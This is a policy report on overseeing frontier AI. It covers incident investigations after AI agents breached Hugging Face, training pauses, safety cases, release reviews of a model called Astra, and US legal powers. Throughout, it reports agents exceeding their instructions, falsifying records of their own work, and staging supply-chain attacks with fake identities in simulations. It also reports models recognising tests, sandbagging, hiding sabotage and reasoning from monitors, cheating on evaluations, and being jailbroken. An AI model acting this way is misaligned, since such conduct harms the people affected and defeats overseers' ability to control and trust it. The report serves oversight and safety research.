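An incident report is most urgent right after the incident, when the developer knows least about it. According to The Decoder, METR thinks independent investigators should establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active, whether the models tried to deceive people, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behavior, and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could provide basic facts sooner. This suggests a short deadline for a first notice and a longer one for the explanation.

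In the first hours of an incident, the overseer would have to rely on the developer's procedures. After the July incident, OpenAI set up its monitors to page researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, they must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If that rule applied to the alert of September 20, OpenAI exceeded its limit by about two hours. An overseer could require regular drills in which the company shows that an alert leads to a stopped run.

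These monitors depend largely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down while working. OpenAI says its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But it had improved the monitors after studying what happened, so this result is weaker evidence of how well they would catch something new. Fortune (2026) points out that other research, including Anthropic's, has found that written reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce the chance of models learning to hide their intentions.

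OpenAI has paused work several times since July. It stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible for the breach on July 25. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: the breach and early evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities.

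The September pause was broader, covering all other training, testing and use with tools for OpenAI's most capable models. It came hours after the company disclosed that agents had acted beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). OpenAI's own report, as quoted by Business Standard, gives the September 20 training run as the reason. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

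In each case, OpenAI decided what to stop and what evidence it needed before starting again. A pause for "models intended for deployment" leaves out research models, such as the one that caused the trouble in July, although OpenAI had already shut that one down separately. An overseer's order should therefore name the models and activities it covers and the conditions for lifting it. Electricity use alone wouldn't prove compliance, because the developer could use the same chips for permitted work. The overseer would need records of individual jobs, or someone on site to check.

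### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them. The investigation of the Hugging Face breach gives some idea of what such evaluators could achieve. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They took no payment and had access to about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' full written reasoning.

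OpenAI had chosen these records, so the investigators tested whether the selection was complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that their records covered the agents that wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. A regulator with only a company's written report couldn't have made that check.

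The investigators had to take other facts on trust. OpenAI stated that it had removed nothing from the records, and the investigators saw no sign that it had. More than 7% of the records contained places where an agent had deliberately falsified what it appeared to be doing. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. An overseer should therefore want some evidence from systems that the model can't reach, such as network equipment under separate control.

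There was also far more material than the three investigators could read, so they used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it, even though that model had taken part in the attack. The agents produced more than a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that the agents lied, but they also think the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without them. An overseer could have a different company's model read the material as well, but its own staff would still have to check samples by hand.

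The terms of access also limited the conclusions. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and it withheld some details of how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators could indicate whether important information was missing. Greenblatt (2026) summarizes the investigation and lists several questions outside its scope, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went and whether the planned remedies would be effective. An overseer would need answers to these questions to decide whether to let testing resume.

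Permanent evaluators could do more than investigators who arrive after a breach. An evaluator who sat with the safety team in May might have heard about the message board and told the security staff, who learned of its importance only later. To be useful to the public, evaluators would need to choose which records they examine, attend discussions about incidents and report directly to the overseer. Otherwise they might see a danger but have no right to tell anyone outside the company. Over time they might also become reluctant to criticize colleagues whose cooperation they need, so an overseer could rotate them between companies.

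This kind of access still depends on each company agreeing to it. In July, Anthropic said it was discussing a review with METR that would include all records of its three incidents and some access to the models. A later Anthropic post described the review as planned.

### Safety cases for training

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Companies in safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why a model is safe enough to train as well as to deploy. Requiring a safety case before a training run may start or continue means that the company has to justify going ahead, instead of its critics having to show why it should stop.

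According to OpenAI, its safety case for the September 20 training run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong. The second seems to have held, since an alert reached a human reviewer, but this did not lead to a prompt stop. Because the company had stated its assumptions, it could recognize that one had failed and ask whether other runs relied on the same restrictions. It then paused its other work on its most capable models.

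Suppose that network restrictions fail for 1% of agents and monitoring misses 10% of those escapes. If the two failures are unrelated, about 10 of every 10,000 agents would get out unnoticed. But an agent that gets past the network restrictions may also be unusually good at evading monitoring. If monitoring missed half of the escapes instead of a tenth, the number would be about 50. A safety case needs evidence that its safeguards don't fail together, and OpenAI's technical report likewise calls for overlapping and independent controls. Such evidence is hard to collect because the failures that matter are rare and may differ with each new model.

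An outsider who had the developer's full argument could check its assumptions one by one. Engineers could try to reach the internet from inside the training environment, plant examples of forbidden behavior to see whether the monitors detect them, and time how long staff take to stop a run. These tests couldn't establish that the developer had thought of every relevant assumption. The developer writes the argument and wants to train the model, so the overseer should have someone else look for assumptions it missed.

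OpenAI says it has since added network blocks at two independent layers. It won't resume training the model that got around the restrictions, even though the training signal had correctly penalized that behavior. It says it will end the pause for the other models only after it has confirmed that the gap is closed and carried out further simulated attacks on the system. An overseer could require the results of both steps before training restarts, and run some of the attacks itself.

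## What would an overseer do before and after a model is released?

By the time a developer wants to release a model, the overseer may already have test results from training. Release brings a new danger because some outside users will want the model to do things the developer forbids. The overseer has to determine what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and who should have access.

OpenAI's review of GPT-6 Astra, which it released on September 3, 2026, is one of the best-documented reviews of this kind. Government and private testers took part, but OpenAI made the release decision itself.

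### The steps of a release review

To start the review, testers need access to at least two versions of the model: the one customers will get, and one with its safeguards off, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which contains the company's published test results, reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, received both kinds. Testers also learn more if they can read the model's chain of thought.

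They then test for dangerous abilities, sometimes with exams. For one exam, scientists wrote up 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves, added mistakes, and asked what had gone wrong. OpenAI set its threshold at 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 human experts, and Astra scored 48%. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which makes similar comparisons, reports that models now far surpass PhD-level experts on its biology questions, but cautions that knowledge alone doesn't make a model as useful in the laboratory as a trained researcher.

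Other tests come closer to a real attack. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a web browser and told it to find a way to break in. Human experts supervised but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had an attack that worked on a version of the browser without some of its protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version.

The overseer would next check the model's safeguards. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also runs classifiers, separate programs that look for harmful content and block it. Four private companies attacked the whole system and could see which layer had stopped each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met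 OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI itself found some jailbreaks that helped with building cyberattacks, and it added protections against them.

A single refusal rate can be misleading because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also ran tests that the model passed only if it resisted every attempt in a series.

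Stronger safeguards also block more legitimate work. In SecureBio's tests, Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the share of harmless requests answered fell from 99% to 95.3%.

The overseer then compares the results with a threshold. A model crosses OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold. However, Irregular, the security company that also tests Anthropic's models, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the seven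 hardest. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading of this evidence. Another developer might have argued that its model had not broken into "many" systems or that the systems weren't "hardened", so an overseer would have to define such words before the tests.

Even a numerical threshold can be hard to set. In one biology test, models predicted how well three bat coronaviruses could enter the cells of different mammals. OpenAI chose a threshold of 0.75 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 0.42, and a version trained to comply with any request scored 0.45. OpenAI says the threshold was difficult to set and calls its approach preliminary.

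Whether a model passes also depends on the baseline. The December 2024 bill would have compared each model with what a person could do without any frontier model. Developers might prefer to compare each one with models people can already use, which makes sense if a danger is already widespread. But each model in a series could then pass by adding only a little danger, even if together they added a lot.

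Finally, the overseer could approve the release, approve a narrower release than the developer wanted, ask for stronger safeguards and another test, or refuse.

### Who gets which version

A developer can turn one set of weights into several products, as OpenAI did with Astra. OpenAI first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and planned to extend it to vetted security professionals through a program called Daybreak Blue. The standard version completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code that shows an attacker could use a flaw, while Astra with Daybreak Blue access completed 92%. Defenders use such code to decide which flaws to fix first. Astra completed only 3.5% of a separate set of more advanced cyber requests, even with Daybreak Blue access.

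The overseer would have to review each of these products separately, because they fail in different ways. Someone who steals a vetted customer's account gets the more permissive version without needing a jailbreak, so OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security before using Daybreak Blue.

| Release | Protections that remain | What the review has to establish |
|---|---|---|
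| Vetted customers | Identity checks, monitoring, refusal of the most dangerous requests | The customers are who they claim to be, and their accounts are secure |
| The public, through the developer's servers | Refusals, classifiers, monitoring, account bans | The safeguards hold against persistent strangers |
| Open weights | Gaps in the model's knowledge, if they are hard to fill | The model is acceptably safe after an attacker has removed its safeguards and trained it further |

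Open-weight release needs the most certainty because nobody can correct a mistake afterward. Reviewers also have to consider that people will build better tools around the model and give it more computing power, so it may become able to do things that no tester could get it to do before release.

Developers can try to make an open model safer by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked well and selectively for protein models, but that the protection might not survive fine-tuning. Reviewers should therefore try to put the missing knowledge back. If they succeed with few resources, the overseer should treat the model as if it had that knowledge from the start.

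A common objection to holding a model back is that others will soon release something equivalent. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released from January to September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. Refusing an open-weight release might therefore gain an overseer only a few months before a comparable model appeared elsewhere. Those months could still be valuable if defenders used the closed model to find and fix flaws.

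Limited access may work less well for specialized biological models because AI agents can increasingly rebuild them from published papers. In SecureBio's tests on six such models, a version of Astra without safeguards produced copies that reached 83% of the published performance on average, up from 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a copy is nearly as good as the original, restricting the original does little unless its developers also withhold the paper.

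### What government testers have found

AISI probably has the most extensive public record of any government tester. It had studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, according to its trends report, and it often gets access before release.

In April 2026 AISI tested an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In "capture the flag" exercises, a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second kind simulates a whole attack. One simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps leading to the takeover of a company's network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, doing so in 3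 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI later received a newer version of the same model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May, reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version had never finished that one. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely, but an overseer that had tested only the earlier version would have underestimated the model.

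Both simulations were easier than many real attacks because nobody was defending the networks and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

These findings don't seem to have determined how Anthropic released the model. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Anthropic itself had announced that Mythos was too dangerous for public release, and the announcement led the White House to rethink its hands-off approach to AI.

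For Astra, AISI instead tested whether the model would stay within its instructions. It built a simulation in which Astra had a very hard cybersecurity task, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so Astra could not harm anyone. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, trying to plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. It created fake identities and made useful contributions to a project to win the trust of the project's developers. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500 runs.

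Astra often requested permission first. In 27% of cases, though, it went ahead after receiving only automated replies, and its reasoning sometimes identified them as automated.

OpenAI had run its own test of this tendency, giving models the hardest tasks from the exercise that led to the Hugging Face breach in July and placing a tempting but forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the target in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Yet AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The two tests involved different temptations, so both results can be correct, but they suggest that Astra's better behavior in situations like the July breach did not fully carry over to a new one. An overseer should be wary of relying on a test that resembles a developer's last known failure, because the developer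 has worked hardest to prevent that failure.

OpenAI knew enough about the problem to include AISI's preliminary results in the system card it published on the day of the release, but it released the model anyway. AISI was still running follow-up experiments at the time, and it published its own account 25 days later, on September 28.

The two unsanctioned actions that GPT-5.6 Sol took during AISI's testing were part of a larger incident. AISI ran the same challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs agents acted against real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, including Sol's two, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and in October it described changes to its security.

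The main US tester is CAISI, a testing center within the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. That month it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, and its agreements allow testing in classified facilities, according to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The testing is voluntary. NIST says the agreements drive "voluntary product improvements" but gives no example of a release that changed as a result. If developers fixed problems without announcing it, the public can't tell how much the testing achieved.

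CAISI has published more about foreign open-weight models, which the government told it to evaluate in the AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covers a Chinese model that CAISI tested in November 2025, the month of its release. Dig.watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the leading US models. These tests came too late to affect a release, but they can still warn defenders and guide buyers. According to NIST, CAISI has also agreed to support tests of models that the federal government is considering buying.

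### How far can tests support a decision?

Tests can underestimate what a model can do. AISI normally allows 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time. In its attack simulations it allowed up to 100 million, and performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker who paid for more tokens could achieve more than the tests showed.

Tests can also overestimate a model's abilities. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of its ability to exploit known flaws in browser software, but in one case it failed with the flaw it was supposed to use and used another from its training data instead. In a biology test that OpenAI has since retired, some versions of the model inferred the number of correct answers from the name of a setting. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

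Testers can reasonably address these problems by allowing larger budgets, reading records of what the model did, and writing new questions. OpenAI, for example, built a test from flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws. This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, because a model can't easily fake a working attack.

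Showing that a model lacks a harmful tendency is much harder. If a model misbehaves in none of 500 independent runs, testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that it misbehaves in less than about 0.6% of such situations. The rate in normal use could be higher if the tests differ from normal use in a way that affects the model's behavior.

One such difference is that models often recognize when they are being tested. Apollo Research, an organization that studies deception by AI models, had three days to examine a nearly final version of Astra and could read its reasoning on two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded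 that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence either way.

OpenAI has partly addressed the problem of models recognizing tests. It had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce the next step in 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents, using a simulated copy of the workspace. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Real tasks are probably harder for a model to recognize as a test than invented ones, but OpenAI could only exclude cases where the model wrote down its suspicion.

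Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In AISI's simulation, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only because it recognized that nobody would be harmed, the results are weaker evidence of how it would behave outside the simulation. AISI notes, though, that in earlier incidents other companies' models had described real parts of their environment as simulated.

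The chain of thought is therefore some of the best evidence testers have about why a model acted as it did, but it is getting less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra writes less of it and more often leaves out incriminating details. It can also control what it writes. When OpenAI told models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra followed the rule 61% of the time for reasoning of roughly a thousand tokens, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 2% for GPT-5.5.

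When OpenAI instructed Astra to deliberately do badly on a test, Astra could do so without the monitors noticing. It could also sometimes hide sabotage from them.

OpenAI gives several reasons for releasing Astra anyway. Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and in other tests Astra broke safety rules less often than its predecessor. A sensitive monitor that saw Astra's actions as well as its reasoning caught nearly all the sabotage. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could conceal complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, disputes this last claim and questions whether some of Astra's better behavior is good news. The two issues are connected, because a model good at recognizing tests and hiding its reasoning would look well behaved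 even if it wasn't.

OpenAI says it will not let monitoring deteriorate beyond "a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it has not published that limit. An overseer could ask for a specific limit before the next model is ready, when the company has less to lose by agreeing.

All this suggests that a test showing a dangerous ability can justify restricting a model, but a clean result should count for less, especially when the developer wants to publish the weights. For a paid service, the overseer can compensate for this weaker evidence by starting with a small group of users and watching what happens.

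### How long should a review take?

The December 2024 bill allowed 90 days for a review, and other proposals would allow 30 or 45. Epoch AI found in 2026 that the leading model stayed in the lead for a median of about seven weeks, or 49 days. A 30-day review would take up about three-fifths of that time, and a 45-day review nearly all of it. A model that led when a 90-day review began would probably be overtaken before it ended, if its competitors didn't also have to wait.

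If every developer faced the same delay, the order of releases would stay roughly the same and customers would get each model later. The delay matters more when some developers are exempt, such as foreign companies that publish their weights. Defenders would also wait longer for tools to fix their software, unless the overseer let them use the model during the review.

The tests can be quick. For example, Astra's attack on the browser took less than two days in total. People need longer to design tests, read the records and work out what a surprising result means. A 30-day review of Astra starting on September 3 would have ended after AISI published its findings, so OpenAI could have responded to them before releasing the model to the public. Apollo might also have reached a firmer conclusion with a month instead of three days.

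An overseer could shorten the wait by starting tests during training, then running a shorter set on the finished model. The second set is necessary because results can change between versions. A later version of Mythos Preview, for example, did better in AISI's simulations than an earlier one. With a very short deadline, the overseer would have little time to write new tests and would depend more on the developer's own.

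### After release

Once a model is public, far more people use it than ever tested it. OpenAI monitors Astra for misuse by customers and for agents that act outside their instructions. To catch such agents, a monitor reads their reasoning and actions and can pause or end a conversation. It runs alongside the agent, so harm may happen before it intervenes. Some customers send each request separately, with nothing to link it to the last, and the monitor can then raise an alert but can't follow the whole task or pause it.

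An overseer could ask developers to report what share of use they monitor, how often they intervene and how quickly. It could also send harmful requests from test accounts to see whether the monitor catches them.

Misuse can be hard to notice because an attacker can divide a harmful project into harmless-looking steps. OpenAI looks for patterns of such steps across sessions and accounts, and may restrict or ban a user. But it can't see what the same person does with another company's model. A public body that received reports from several developers might be able to connect the reports, although it would need strict limits on the personal information it collected.

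Developers should also have to report serious new jailbreaks, even if nobody has used them to cause harm. The most serious are universal jailbreaks, which work for many different forbidden requests. In February 2026, AISI presented an automated method for creating them against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak might give a member of the public much the same help as a vetted customer, and the overseer's reasons for approving the release would no longer hold. OpenAI says it is working with other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. An overseer could use such a scale to set deadlines, allowing one day for the most serious jailbreaks and longer for others. The reports would have to stay confidential until the developer had fixed the problem.

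The overseer also needs to know when to test a model again. New weights are an obvious reason, but a model can become more dangerous without them. On September 29, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a section to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that use the model. An agent that runs all day has more chances to do something unwanted than a chatbot that answers one question at a time. New tools, larger computing budgets and access for many more people should also lead to at least a brief review.

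If something goes wrong, an overseer could order the developer to make the model refuse more requests from everyone, as OpenAI can already make Astra do for accounts it considers risky. The overseer could also order the developer to turn off one feature, limit the model to vetted customers or withdraw it. A sudden withdrawal could disrupt hospitals and other organizations that rely on the model. Customers should therefore know in advance which older version they would fall back on, but a developer that deletes its older models may have no safe version to offer.

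### Who decided about Astra?

OpenAI made all the main decisions about Astra under its own rules. It delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. Its internal safety advisory group then made a recommendation, and its leadership judged the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI also decided to limit the advanced cyber features. The full report on the safeguards is confidential because it could help attackers, so outsiders have only a summary. A public overseer could read the full report without publishing it.

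The decision to restrict the cyber features seems sensible, and it had a downside for OpenAI, which warned customers that the extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. But OpenAI could lift the restrictions whenever it judged that the safeguards had improved, and its published plans already included wider access. Under a tiered license, it would first have had to persuade an overseer that the safeguards were good enough.

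OpenAI was stricter with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. So a company can stop a release without a government order, even when it has a commercial reason to go ahead. But the public learned of the decision from a newspaper and doesn't know how often the model failed or how OpenAI decided that was too often. Other developers may be about to release models with the same fault, and an overseer with access to OpenAI's tests could run them on those models.

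## What can governments already require or order?

The United States has no federal law written to oversee frontier models, so officials have relied on older powers, voluntary agreements and pressure. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have such laws, which mostly concern what developers must publish and report. The older powers can still have drastic effects. In June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two new models for all customers worldwide, one of them for 19 days.

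### What older federal laws can reach

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memo from the Institute for Law & AI, reviews existing government powers that could support the tracking and licensing of AI hardware, training and release. It concludes that a full oversight regime would almost certainly need a new law, but that some existing powers could cover parts of one. The memo ranks these powers by how useful they are likely to be.

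Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a law dating from the Korean War, lets the President collect information for "national defense", a term Congress has widened to cover many kinds of emergency. The Biden administration used this power to require reports under Executive Order 14110. The power can cover both hardware and development, because the government can ask who owns large computing clusters and who is training large models. Past administrations had mostly used it for one-off industry surveys, and some Republicans and industry groups questioned whether the order used it legally. LawAI thought their arguments were weak but considered indefinite reporting unusual.

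Title I of the Act lets the President decide who gets scarce goods. In theory, the Commerce Department could allocate AI chips only to companies that met its safety requirements, or order the others to prioritize different work over frontier models. This would amount to a licensing requirement for hardware and training. LawAI considers this unlikely because no president has used the power to allocate goods since the end of the Cold War. Even during the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used only its related power over contracts, to increase production of goods such as masks and ventilators rather than to restrict what companies produced. When LawAI wrote, the Act was due to expire in September 2025, so the government can use it now only if Congress has extended it.

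Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, once the President has declared an emergency that comes largely from abroad, the government can investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or citizen. The Biden administration used the Act as the legal basis for its proposed checks on foreign cloud customers. LawAI suggests that the government could also use it at release, for example by making American developers undergo safety evaluations before they sell subscriptions abroad. However, the Act exempts "informational materials", and it is unclear whether courts would count model weights among them. The Act would not cover an American developer that trained a model at home and sold it only to Americans.

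The government could avoid some of these limits by using federal contracts. Courts generally let the President attach conditions to contracts if the conditions have a reasonably close connection to economical and efficient purchasing. A contract could therefore forbid the supplier to release any very large model that had not passed a specified review. This would work like a license for companies that want government business. A developer could avoid the condition by giving up that business, but LawAI thinks the government could partly prevent this by also forbidding its suppliers to deal with companies that ignore the conditions.

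The government has since shown how much pressure it can apply as a customer, though for a different purpose. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered all federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's models. The company had refused a Pentagon contract term allowing use "for any lawful purpose" because it wanted exemptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which barred defense contractors from using its models in government work, and Anthropic went to court. A government can use this kind of pressure to make a developer either add safety restrictions or drop them.

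The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. When it sued companies over poor data security, most of them settled and agreed to adopt certain practices and accept outside audits. In a few cases the settlement also required the company to delete models it had built from illegally collected data. LawAI thinks the FTC could try the same approach with developers that release models carelessly, but it would have to proceed case by case, and consumer law is an awkward way to deal with weapons. The FTC's power to study an industry may be more useful for oversight, because the agency can make companies hand over confidential information without accusing them of anything.

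Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to a power to shut down AI systems. In a war or national emergency, it lets the President close or take control of devices that emit certain radio frequencies and could serve as navigational aids beyond five miles. A creative reading of this provision could cover most of the computers in a data center. No president has used it, and LawAI doubts that one will for AI.

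Among existing laws, export law matters most. The Export Administration Regulations cover software and data as well as goods, and showing something to a foreign citizen can count as an export even if it never leaves the country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can also require one company to get a license for particular transactions by sending it an "is informed" letter, which avoids the slow process of writing a rule. In August 2022, such a letter immediately barred Nvidia from shipping certain chips to China and Russia without a license.

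However, export law generally doesn't apply to software that anyone can freely obtain and pass on, so it can restrict a paid service but probably not an open-weight model once the developer has published it. Requiring a license to publish the model would also raise First Amendment problems. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules that prohibited the publication of encryption software. LawAI thinks the case for restricting model weights may be stronger, since people can't read weights, which only tell a computer what to do.

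### A voluntary review before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. The order gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

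The order therefore covers models based only on their measured hacking ability, with no compute threshold. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Officials and the developer work together to choose these partners, which might include operators of power grids or hospitals. The order sets no minimum time between the release to partners and the public release, so partners might have only a few days to use the model to fix their own systems. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days of access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive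 order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

The order's section on frontier models expressly does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. This limit applies only to that section, and another clause preserves the agencies' other legal powers. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to impose a license requirement.

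Even developers that want to take part face some uncertainty. In the WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the government has no deadline to respond. A developer would also struggle to contest a decision that its model is covered, because the record is classified and the order doesn't define the standard. The Congressional Research Service adds that the order relies on money Congress had already approved, so it is unclear who will pay for the extra work. It also notes that a voluntary system leaves gaps whenever a major developer declines to join.

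### The license order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, according to the company's chronology, which Willison (2026) reproduces. Fable, the public version, was built on Mythos, with safeguards meant to keep users from reaching Mythos's hacking abilities. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) recounts that a researcher at Amazon found a way around the safeguards within days, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government.

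On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it, until further notice, to get a license before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobedience but gave no reason for the order. Bloomberg saw a copy of the letter, and The Straits Times carried its report as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

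"Foreign person" included non-citizens living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at such short notice, so that night it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) told customers that its other models would keep working.

Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. Officials had told it about a jailbreak, which the company believed unlocked Mythos's abilities in only one specific case and left the other safeguards intact. Anthropic also said the same technique could get similar help from models already on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything. This is a reasonable objection, since every known safeguard has some weakness.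 But the government never published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the jailbreak was as narrow as Anthropic said. Kahn quotes a less sympathetic cybersecurity researcher, who thought a company that describes its product as a weapon in its publicity should expect a government to believe it.

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions for the letter, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's article in Mondaq, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets the Bureau require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

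Both uses were new. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, although the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 had covered model weights. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export, as long as no software or technical information changes hands. The second provision concerns particular countries, but the letter applied worldwide, including to Canada and Japan. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual grounds to worry about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for basing a worldwide restriction on that concern.

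A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. A court may never decide whether it did, because the restrictions lasted only 18 days.

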